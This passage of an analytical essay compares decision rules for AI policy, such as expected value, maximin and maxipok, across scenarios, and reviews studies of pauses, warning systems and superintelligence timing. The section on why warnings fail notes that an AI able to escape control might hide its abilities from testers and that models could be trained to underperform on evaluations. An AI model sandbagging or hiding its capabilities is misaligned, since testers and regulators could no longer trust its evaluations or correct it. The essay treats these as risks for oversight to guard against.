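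Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, bases its objection on that condition. In its example, terrorists could soon build weapons able to kill everyone. Maxipok favours a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, even though it would also entrench authoritarian control and lower the value of the future by 5%.

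MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the future when humanity avoids it, the change in expected value is:

(P(new) − P(old)) × K(old) + P(new) × (K(new) − K(old))

With the present future worth 100, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government therefore makes things worse by 4, but Maxipok includes only the first part.

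They consider three reasons to think that the second part is always small. Surviving societies might converge on a near-best form, the value of the future might have an upper limit that most good futures approach, or the best uses of resources might be vastly better than all others. They find all three inadequate. Against convergence, for example, they point out that a dictator with permanent power could learn what is good and not care, or choose never to find out.

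The objection shows when maxipok is a good approximation to expected value. In the running example, the payoffs outside total loss span 140 points. If L is 1,000, that range is 14% of L, which is too much to ignore, and at p = 2% expected value favours Licence. If L is a trillion, the range is negligible and expected value favours Moratorium, as maxipok does. Before using two categories, a decision-maker has to judge that the catastrophe is far larger than every other difference in the table, which is a cardinal judgement.

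### What each rule leaves to be chosen

Each of these rules requires at least one choice that evidence and calculation can't settle. The table lists these choices and the values of L at which Moratorium wins under each rule when p is 2%. For Farber's principle, p ranges from 0 to 10% instead.

| Rule | Left to the decision-maker | Moratorium wins when |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Nothing beyond the probabilities and payoffs | L is above 11,100 |
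| VaR, 5th percentile | The percentile | Never |
| CVaR, worst 5% | The share of cases in the tail | L is above 482 |
| Safety first, CVaR floor of −100 | The share and the floor | L is between 908 and 3,040 |
| Limited degree of confidence, β = 0.8 | The share and the weight | L is above 2,250 |
| Farber's principle, α = 0.5 | The best and worst cases, and α | L is above 4,300 |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(x) = x² | The function r | L is above 5,200 |
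| Maxipok | Which outcomes count as catastrophes | L has any positive value |

Safety first gives no answer when L is above 3,040, because even Moratorium then falls below the floor. The government would have to lower its floor or look for a fourth policy. When L is 100 million, every other rule in the table except VaR leads to Moratorium, so the extra choices matter mainly when L is in the hundreds or thousands.

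## Warnings, reversibility and the chance to choose again

The methods so far treat the government's choice as final, but real governments can often change course, except after a total loss. A government can tighten Licence the next year, for example, or lift Moratorium. Some options therefore leave more room for later choices than others, and the payoff table does not show this.

### The value of waiting to learn

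In the 1970s, economists worked out what the chance to choose again later is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest.

Suppose a road is worth 60 if a city builds it now and 50 if it builds it next year. The forest in its way is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and the city will know which by next year. A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average, 50, builds now, because 60 is more than 50. But if the city waits, it can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and build a road worth 50 if the forest is worth 0, so waiting is worth 75 on average. Henry proved that planners who substitute averages like this make irreversible choices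 too often, even if they are neutral about risk. Expected value still gives the right answer if the planner includes waiting as an option.

The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Here that value is 25, because waiting is worth 75 if the city learns the forest's value and 50 if it does not. If the city would learn nothing from a year's delay, it should build at once.

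Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This assumption only partly fits AI, because developers learn some things about a system only by building it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can scale up a technology but cannot scale it back. The technology is either good or bad for society. The firm can learn which by scaling up, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. The regulator does not know exactly how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

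An adaptive speed limit provably gives the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the point where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and it adjusts the cap as information arrives. A firm may stay below the cap to keep the chance of stopping later, and society also gains from that caution. The result combines two of the earlier methods. The regulator guards against the worst case for what the firm knows and wants, but assigns a probability to the technology being good.

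### Taking the same risk again

A policymaker who can choose again can also take the same risk again, and small risks accumulate. Taking a 1% chance of ruin 100 times leaves about a 37% chance of survival (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The 37% figure is correct only if the risk in each round is independent. If the 1% instead reflects uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether a technology fails on its first use, surviving the first round rules out the danger, and the chance of surviving all 100 rounds is still 99%. The running example contains both kinds of risk. Whether Loss of control is the true scenario is a fixed fact, but within that scenario the danger may recur. If the 30% chance of total loss under Licence and the 5% chance under Moratorium applied to every decade, the chances of surviving five decades would be 17% and 77%.

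Repeated risk is much less dangerous if people learn to reduce it. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each round, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many rounds there are.

Limits on risk per month therefore need a time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a monthly limit in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company poses, and the government would cap it at, for example, 1% per month. If three companies stayed at that cap for a year, their combined risk would be about 30%. The group calls this cap enormously high and compares it with the American aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour. It accepts the higher figure because it thinks a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts could carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that the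 limit might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

### A warning system for Licence

Suppose the government adds a warning system to Licence. If testers find signs that developers are losing control, the country switches to Moratorium. The system triggers the switch in 70% of cases when Loss of control is the true scenario and in 10% of cases otherwise. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the switch always comes in time and brings the full Moratorium payoff.

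In Safe, the payoff becomes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73. In Loss of control, it becomes 0.3 × −300 + 0.7 × −50 = −125. The payoffs in Rivalry and Plateau are 41 and 14. The table compares Licence with and without warnings at L = 1,000.

| Method | Licence | Licence with warnings | Choice once warnings are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank score | 4 | 4 | Accelerate |
| Worst payoff (maximin) | −300 | −125 | Moratorium |
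| Largest regret | 250 | 75 | Licence with warnings |
| Highest p at critical level 0 | 13.9% | 25.4% | Licence with warnings |
| Expected value at p = 10% | 13.5 | 25.9 | Licence with warnings |

Adding the warning system doesn't change Licence's rank-based score, because Licence still comes second in every scenario. Even a 99% detection rate would leave the score at 4. If the table lists Licence both with and without warnings, the version with warnings scores 5 points to the other's 7, because false alarms make it slightly worse in three scenarios and it is better in only one.

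Under maximin, the government still chooses Moratorium, but the value of L at which it gives up Licence rises from 133 to 320. If the analyst lists chance outcomes separately, the options still tie.

Minimax regret now selects Licence with warnings instead of Moratorium, whose largest regret is 100. The government switches to Moratorium only when L exceeds about 1,330, up from 400.

A government that knew the true scenario in advance could choose the best option for it, giving an expected value of 49 at p = 10%. That is 35.5 more than plain Licence, and the warning system provides 12.4 of that gain. If p is below about 3.1%, false alarms lose more expected value than detecting real dangers saves, so plain Licence is better. If p is above about 40%, the government should choose Moratorium from the start.

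Supporters of Accelerate could make the same argument for building fast and stopping at the first warning. But fast development leaves less time for testing. If, as a result, only 20% of dangers trigger a switch, with the same 10% rate of false alarms, the expected value rises from −46 to −33, still far below Licence. Even with 70% detection it would be only 14.4, because each missed danger still brings the full loss of 1,000. Warnings would have to catch about 82% of dangers for Accelerate to match Licence with warnings.

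### What makes warnings fail

At p = 10% and with 10% false alarms, the warning system improves Licence only if it detects more than about 20% of dangers. Detection is likely to be hardest in the worst cases, since an AI able to escape human control may be able to hide its abilities from testers. Companies may also have reasons to hide them. The AI Futures Project worries that companies could train models to underperform on tests that would trigger stricter limits, although it expects auditors to be able to detect this.

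Officials also have to act on the warning. If they ignored half of all warnings, true and false alike, the system would be worth 6.2 instead of 12.4. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies have clear internal triggers but leave out how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together, so these groups might first discuss it during a crisis. False alarms make a response less likely because they damage the system's credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed.

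Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. These measures would make a warning harder to ignore but would not improve the test that produces it.

Experience can't provide a warning if the first failure is final. The AI Futures Project therefore wants assessors to estimate risk before each period and check that companies have plans for events such as a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. These estimates are subjective, and the group expects companies to press assessors to lower them.

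### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, build a whole strategy for AI policy on the value of later choices. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Its abilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
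- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

They conclude that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. Companies would report on their most advanced models, and the law would protect employees who disclose serious dangers. Governments would test models, hire experts and help companies protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Theft is hard to reverse because a government cannot control a model that a foreign power already holds.

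Winter and Bullock also want agencies to be able to update legal definitions. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. That threshold would have been nearly obsolete within months, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model.

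In the running example, a warning system without false alarms would give Licence payoffs of 80, 50, 15 and −125, which dominate those of plain Licence. Winter and Bullock claim that their measures come close to this, since they expect them to cost taxpayers money but hardly slow innovation. The main objection is that new powers would lead to false alarms, because regulators may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen and rely on oversight by elected officials. They also exclude broader emergency powers from their proposals because governments could abuse them.

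This objection is more serious when p is small. If the warning system detects 70% of dangerous cases and L = 1,000, it improves Licence at p = 10% as long as fewer than about 34% of safe cases trigger it. At p = 2%, the limit is about 6%. People who think the danger is small therefore have good reason to worry more about overzealous regulators.

The case for almost unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock argue that a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify the cost of a measure, given the stakes. But the measure's expected value also depends on the size of the impact, which could be very small.

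Winter and Bullock's strategy is least clear about when to regulate. They warn that governments cannot wait for unmistakable danger before building capacity, because by then it would probably be too late for a proportionate response. The same reasoning applies to using that capacity, yet they would hold back strong regulation until the need for it becomes clear. A reader replying to Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, similarly wrote that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Winter and Bullock offer a partial answer in if-then commitments, rules that take effect only when a specified trigger occurs. The warning system in the running example is such a rule, so it depends on a reliable trigger.

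### When a pause lowers total risk

A pause gives people time to learn but may prolong their exposure to danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models both effects for an AI laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research.

The model includes two sources of danger. State hazard builds up each month that an AI system of a given capability exists. Step hazard comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the laboratory makes it. Slower development therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Delay helps if researchers use the extra time to make later systems less dangerous.

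Suppose the laboratory pauses and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. The pause lowers total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Total hazard H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% risk is a hazard of about 1.39.

Gan's numerical scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgements of an 18-month transition and a 75% risk at full speed. At the start, a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 0.12, while standing still for that month adds only 0.002. A 12-month pause at the start reduces the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's 40% figure, so this result is not independent evidence.

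The benefit of pausing shrinks as development continues, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the total hazard lies ahead. From about month 16, pausing raises total risk. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months, so a warning system that reacts only to obvious danger could trigger the pause too late.

A later pause can be better than an immediate one. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the transition and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about month 9. With research computing power moved to safety during the pause, the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

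When safety research achieves nothing, a permanent limit on research computing power always raises total risk, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability. In the scenario, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk. But a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even without any learning. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the laboratory then passes through the more dangerous levels faster. From about month 13, this effect is too small to offset the exposure during the pause.

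Gan also asks whether a regulator can promise both a monthly limit on hazard and a delay of at most a year. It cannot if safety research is less than 57% as productive as estimated, and the answer is unknown between 57% and 69%. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as estimated, a laboratory can keep both promises by spending a year on safety research alone and then repeating its original development path. In info-gap terms, this plan tolerates a 31% error in the estimated productivity. With an error that large, it leaves an 8% risk. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services under the plan.

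The monthly limit alone gives much less protection. If three companies each ran the scenario's maximum risk of about 1.6% per month for 30 months, the total risk would be 77%. All these figures depend on how much safety research reduces hazard, which nobody has measured.

### Ending a pause

If the tests are equally accurate, starting with Licence and switching to Moratorium after a warning has the same payoffs on the table as starting with Moratorium and switching to Licence after an all-clear. In both cases they are 73, 41, 14 and −125. The plans differ before the test gives a result, when the country is exposed to danger under Licence and gives up benefits under Moratorium. If the test never gives a clear result, the starting policy stays in place.

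The end of a pause can also be dangerous. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's warning that a moratorium could let computing power accumulate and leave many developers just below the forbidden level, ready to race once the moratorium ends. In Gan's model, faster progress after a pause can lower risk, but only because the hazard of each step does not depend on speed. If rapid gains were more dangerous than slow ones, catching up could add risk.

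Gan's plan to learn first avoids the sudden acceleration. After a year in which computing power quadruples, a laboratory can match its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, so the regulator would have to keep limiting research after the pause officially ended.

A pause can also last too long. Winter and Bullock argue that regulation is harder to undo than people expect, and this would apply to Moratorium too. Suppose the government could discover false alarms early enough to recover half of the loss they cause. At p = 10%, the expected value of Licence with warnings would rise from 25.9 to 28.5. But the government might also lift some justified moratoria by mistake, and if it did so in more than about one case in seven, the gain would disappear. At L = 1,000,000, one mistake in about 7,000 would be enough to cancel the gain.

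## How published comparisons of AI strategies combine their scenarios

In the running example, the government can choose any of its three policies, depending on the method it uses. The table lists the choices from the earlier sections for losses of 1,000 and a million. Where a method needs a probability for Loss of control, p is 2%, except in the info-gap analysis, which starts from an estimate of 1%.

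| Method | Choice at L = 1,000 | Choice at L = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Total of heat-map scores | Accelerate and Licence tie | Accelerate and Licence tie |
| Variance voting, equal weights | Licence | Licence |
| Maximin | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Minimax regret | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Info-gap, critical level 0 | Licence | No option meets the level |
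| Expected value | Licence | Moratorium |
| VaR, 5th percentile | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Maxipok | Moratorium | Moratorium |

Only info-gap analysis and expected value give a different answer when the loss becomes a thousand times larger. If the analyst separately lists the chance outcomes within the Loss of control scenario, all three policies tie under maximin.

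Researchers who compare real AI strategies face the same choice of method, and several of them do not state which one they used.

### A map of winners

A 2024 comparison covers three strategies for governing transformative AI, which it defines as starting when AI can fully replace a human remote worker. Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who use their lead to build defences against dangerous AI. Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes over the leading laboratories, formally or in effect, and races ahead of its rivals. Under Global Moratorium, international controls on computing power slow or stop AI development above a certain capability level.

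The scenarios combine two unknowns: how long transformative AI will take to arrive, and how hard alignment is, meaning the problem of getting powerful AI systems to act as people intend. The result is a heat map that shows the preferred strategy for each combination. In simplified form:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
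| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development, with stronger rules | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

The map is based on an ordered list of priorities. Avoiding human extinction and futures dominated by suffering comes first, followed by avoiding permanent authoritarian rule. Keeping society open to later moral progress comes near the end. Lower priorities matter once a strategy has achieved the higher ones.

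If analysts applied this order strictly, it would work like maxipok. A moratorium with a 4.9% risk of extinction would beat cooperation with a 5% risk, whatever benefits it gave up. The analysts, however, treat Cooperative Development as the default partly because a moratorium gives up hugely beneficial technology. They must therefore have weighed benefits against risks in some cells, but they do not specify the weights.

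The map also assumes that the reader has no preference between the strategies before considering the two unknowns. The analysis calls this assumption unrealistic but uses it to isolate the effect of each unknown. A reader who already thinks Strategic Advantage would probably lead to a world war should therefore not adopt it just because it comes out best in one cell. The map leaves out feasibility too, although the analysis judges Cooperative Development the easiest of the three strategies to enact and Global Moratorium the hardest.

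A government cannot look up its strategy on the map because it does not know which cell it is in. The domain criterion chooses the strategy that wins the most cells. In the simplified table this is Cooperative Development, which wins five of the nine. The count depends on how the analyst draws the grid. Splitting the last column in two, for example, would give Cooperative Development three more cells. A government that expects transformative AI within five years would use only the first column, where Cooperative Development wins no cells.

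The map omits how good each strategy is in the cells it loses, which maximin, minimax regret and expected value all need. It would look the same whether Cooperative Development was a close second or a disaster in those cells. A map of winners for the running example would show Accelerate in Safe, Rivalry and Plateau, and Moratorium in Loss of control. Licence would not appear, although it has the highest expected value at L = 1,000 for any p between 1.6% and 18.5%.

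Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, accepts that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others. People then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. The group also gives a good reason for using a grid, which is that two unknowns can interact. A planner may generally prefer slow progress to fast, but prefer fast progress if alignment turns out to be easy.

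Grids soon become too large to manage, however. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews used 14 unknowns with 47 possible values in total, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios.

The 2024 analysis gives one argument useful to a government that does not know which cell it is in. Cooperative Development leaves the most room to change course, because a government can tighten its rules step by step into a moratorium. Leaving Strategic Advantage is much harder, because a race damages the trust that cooperation needs. The argument depends on the value of being able to choose later, and it requires some confidence that warnings will come in time.

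### Ratings against four kinds of catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from AI, published a similar comparison in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its technical governance team describes four courses the world could take. Under Off Switch and Halt, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI development and eventually stop it. Under a US National Project, the American government races for control of advanced AI. Light-Touch roughly continues the present arrangement. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries slow each other down by threatening to attack rival projects.

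The team calls these courses scenarios, but they are the options in this comparison. The columns are four kinds of catastrophe, which are closer to criteria than to possible states of the world.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
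| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Lock-in means the world gets stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a stable global dictatorship. The team concludes that every strategy except Off Switch and Halt carries an unacceptable risk.

Off Switch and Halt dominates the other three strategies in this table, so it would rank first under maximin, the Borda count or any weighted total, however large the loss from extinction. People who disagree with the conclusion have to dispute the ratings or the choice of columns rather than the rule for combining them.

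The result depends heavily on which columns the table includes. MIRI's team lists slower benefits from AI as a disadvantage of a halt and fast economic benefit as an advantage of Light-Touch, but rates neither. If the table had a column for lost benefits, Off Switch and Halt would probably do worst in it and would no longer dominate. A government would then have to weigh those benefits against the catastrophes, but the labels Low, Mid and High don't show how far apart the risks are.

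The team also mentions that a halt is difficult to implement, but the ratings do not account for this. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of losing control is 5% under a working halt, 25% under Threat of Sabotage and 50% under Light-Touch. If an attempt to halt fails half the time and leaves the world in Light-Touch, its overall risk is 27.5%, slightly worse than Threat of Sabotage. A strategy can therefore dominate the others if it is assumed to succeed, but not once its chance of failure is counted.

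Among the other three courses, Threat of Sabotage dominates the US National Project. Threat of Sabotage does better than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse but worse on war. Choosing between them requires a view on how much worse extinction is than a great-power war, and on how large the gaps between the labels are.

### Life expectancy as the payoff

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explicitly compares expected values, measuring payoffs in remaining years of life for people alive today. Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is like "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

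His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching gives the longer expected life if

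(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33.3%. If life after a successful launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6% for 1,400 years and 66.7% for 60 years.

Other methods give different answers from the same payoffs.

| Option | Launch would succeed | Launch would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,400 | 0 |
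| Never launch | 40 | 40 |

Rank-based scoring produces a tie if the two scenarios have equal weight. Maximin favours never launching, even if a launch is almost certain to succeed, because 40 years is better than none. Minimax regret favours launching, because the largest regret is 40 years for a launch and 1,360 years for never launching. It would favour launching even if x were 99%, a higher risk than expected value allows.

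The limit is so high because each person loses only 40 years of life to extinction in this model. That loss is small compared with the possible gain, whereas the loss in the running example at L = 1,000 is ten times the best payoff. The model's loss is relatively small because it assumes that only existing people count and that each extra year of life is worth as much as the last.

We can relax the first assumption by letting F be the value of all future generations, in life-years per person now alive. If humanity is sure to survive without superintelligence, launching is better when x is below 1,360/(1,400 + F). This limit is about 12% when F is 10,000 and about 0.14% when F is a million. Assuming sure survival overstates the case for never launching, because other dangers could also end the human future, and Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce some of them.

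*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) presents a model in which a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Both models therefore imply that counting only the present generation increases the acceptable risk.

The second assumption matters just as much. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, although the expected number of years is the same. Bostrom therefore also uses a standard formula in which extra years are worth less the longer a life already is, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics research. In the simple model, this lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to about 93%. A curvature of 0.9 would lower it to about 30%. At 1 or above, immediate death becomes infinitely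 bad, and no risk is acceptable.

### How long to wait

Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk, but about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The entries below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assume that research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
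| Life-years count equally | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | Launch at once | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and later life twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 6.7 years |
| As above, with curvature of 0.26 | Launch at once | Wait 1.1 years | Wait 8.4 years |

In the first row, it is best to launch when the remaining risk has fallen to about 19%. By then, another year of research would save fewer expected life-years than would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year. The best wait is shorter when safety research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research soon reduces the risk and slow research reduces it too little to justify waiting.

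He also distinguishes the time before people can build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most intellectual tasks) from the time after. Researchers would probably learn most about safety once they could study the finished system, so his model often recommends building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. In a version with safety tests, people launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. The tests raise expected value in the model, but only if decision-makers act on the results, as with the warning system for Licence.

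### Replies to the surgery argument

In the critical essay *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's model excludes future people and counts years of well-being instead of what people want. He expects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom doesn't discuss.

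The objection about consent is different in kind from the others. A larger L could account for people's concern about future generations, but no payoff in the table could represent the right to refuse a gamble. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a launch would impose the gamble on everyone, including people who had refused it.

In the forum discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the human future on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he considers the perspective of existing people only one part of a more complex ethical view. He had already published several papers from the perspective of all future generations, and he saw value in working out what each perspective implies.

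This reply is reasonable for the theory, but it limits what the 97% figure can support. A government that gives weight to both perspectives cannot use that figure as its own limit, and even a small weight on future generations can lower that limit substantially. *Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating* takes the opposite side, disputing that extinction risk deserves an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary risks lack. In the formula, the two camps disagree mainly about F.

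Another reader pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model has no such outcome, so its worst payoff is 0. If failure meant 1,400 years of life so bad that they counted as −1,400, the acceptable risk of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%.

According to a footnote in the paper, x can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The formula then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. A third reader thought that almost everyone would reject the certain deaths as horrible, and that the gamble is worse because it might leave nobody to rebuild. Expected life-years don't distinguish the two because they don't measure how deaths are distributed or whether humanity survives.

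Bostrom states that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving development to less careful countries or by becoming permanent. These scenarios give a moratorium a bad worst case too, and his formal models leave most of them out.

### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones framed a similar trade-off in terms of income in a 2024 article, *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to Bostrom, the article studies a planner who chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

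A calculation with round numbers shows why. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and consumption stays constant once the planner turns it off. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption in every later year by 10% but adds a 1% risk of losing all later life. The planner should therefore continue as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a person's yearly consumption. Suppose it is worth six times yearly consumption at the start.

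The curvature γ measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If consumption rises by 1 per cent, the value of one more unit falls by about γ per cent.

| Curvature γ | Planner runs the AI for | Consumption grows by a factor of | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 | 2.4% |

The technology is the same in every row. With a higher γ, people soon get most of the benefit that money can bring, so being alive becomes more valuable relative to further income. The loss from extinction also grows as people get richer, because they have more to lose.

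A planner using maximin would never run the AI, since extinction is the worst outcome and any use of the AI makes it possible. A planner maximizing expected value would accept some risk, but how much depends on γ. Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of more than seven.

Bostrom also reports that the planner in Jones's model accepts a much larger total risk if AI reduces death rates as well as raising incomes. This fits the results above, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. In both models, the highest acceptable risk therefore comes from the prospect of much longer lives.

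### Avoiding disaster on any path

Two publications from the RAND Corporation treat the problem as one of national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, reject an all-out American race for AGI because it creates serious security risks. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is inspired by how the two superpowers stabilized their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

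Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The first aim resembles a fixed minimum standard that a strategy must meet in every scenario, and the second reflects the value of being able to choose later. Neither aim requires a probability for each course. But if disaster remains possible under every strategy, the first aim excludes them all, as the floor in a safety-first rule would.

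Such preparations can strengthen the case for speed or for caution, depending on which column of the table they improve. In the running example, Licence has the highest expected value at p = 2% and L = 1,000. If greater resilience halved L, Accelerate would overtake it, by 48.8 to 44.4. If protection against rivals raised Moratorium's payoff in Rivalry from −40 to 10, Moratorium would overtake Licence once L passed about 7,800 rather than 11,100. The emphasis on conflict and weapons suggests that the strategy would do more in Rivalry than in Loss of control.

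*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game, so the scenarios in each country's payoff table are the other country's choices. Cooperation by both sides produces the most economic growth, but in the basic game each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the situation less stable, while a shared existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

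An invented example shows how the size of a shared loss can change such a game. The payoffs are for one country.

| Choice | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 30 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 50 | 10 |

Sabotage dominates, because 50 is better than 30 and 10 is better than 0. Now suppose that each country's sabotage adds a 1% chance of total loss for both, which subtracts 0.01L from each country's expected payoff. If L is below 1,000, sabotage still dominates. If L is above 2,000, cooperation dominates. If L is between 1,000 and 2,000, each country does best by doing the opposite of its rival.

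A ranking of the four outcomes is therefore enough to solve the game, but the ranking depends on L and on what each government believes about the risk. If one government thinks L is 10,000 and the other thinks total loss is impossible, the second will still choose sabotage.

### Studies that score options across scenarios

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes software for applying robust decision making, the simulation method developed at RAND, to AI governance. Its author knows of nobody who already uses the method this way. Analysts would test policies across tens of thousands of scenarios and agree in advance on the signs that should trigger a change of plan. The paper notes that if many think tanks build on one shared model, they may all overlook the same failure.

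*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* applies several decision rules to one table of judgements, without simulation. The options are capabilities a government could have in a crisis, such as being able to contain a deployed AI model. The scenarios fall into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, and aimed to include one scenario for each of the eight combinations. If several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the most severe.

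They judged whether each capability would apply in a scenario, whether a government could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. A capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it meets that rule's conditions. For example, a capability passes the "no-regret" rule if it applies, is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects. This rule does not calculate regret in Savage's sense.

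The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions passed in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models in 32%, the highest share. The researchers suggest that a government could start building some capabilities before it decides on its attitude to risk. They consider the ranking tentative because they rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

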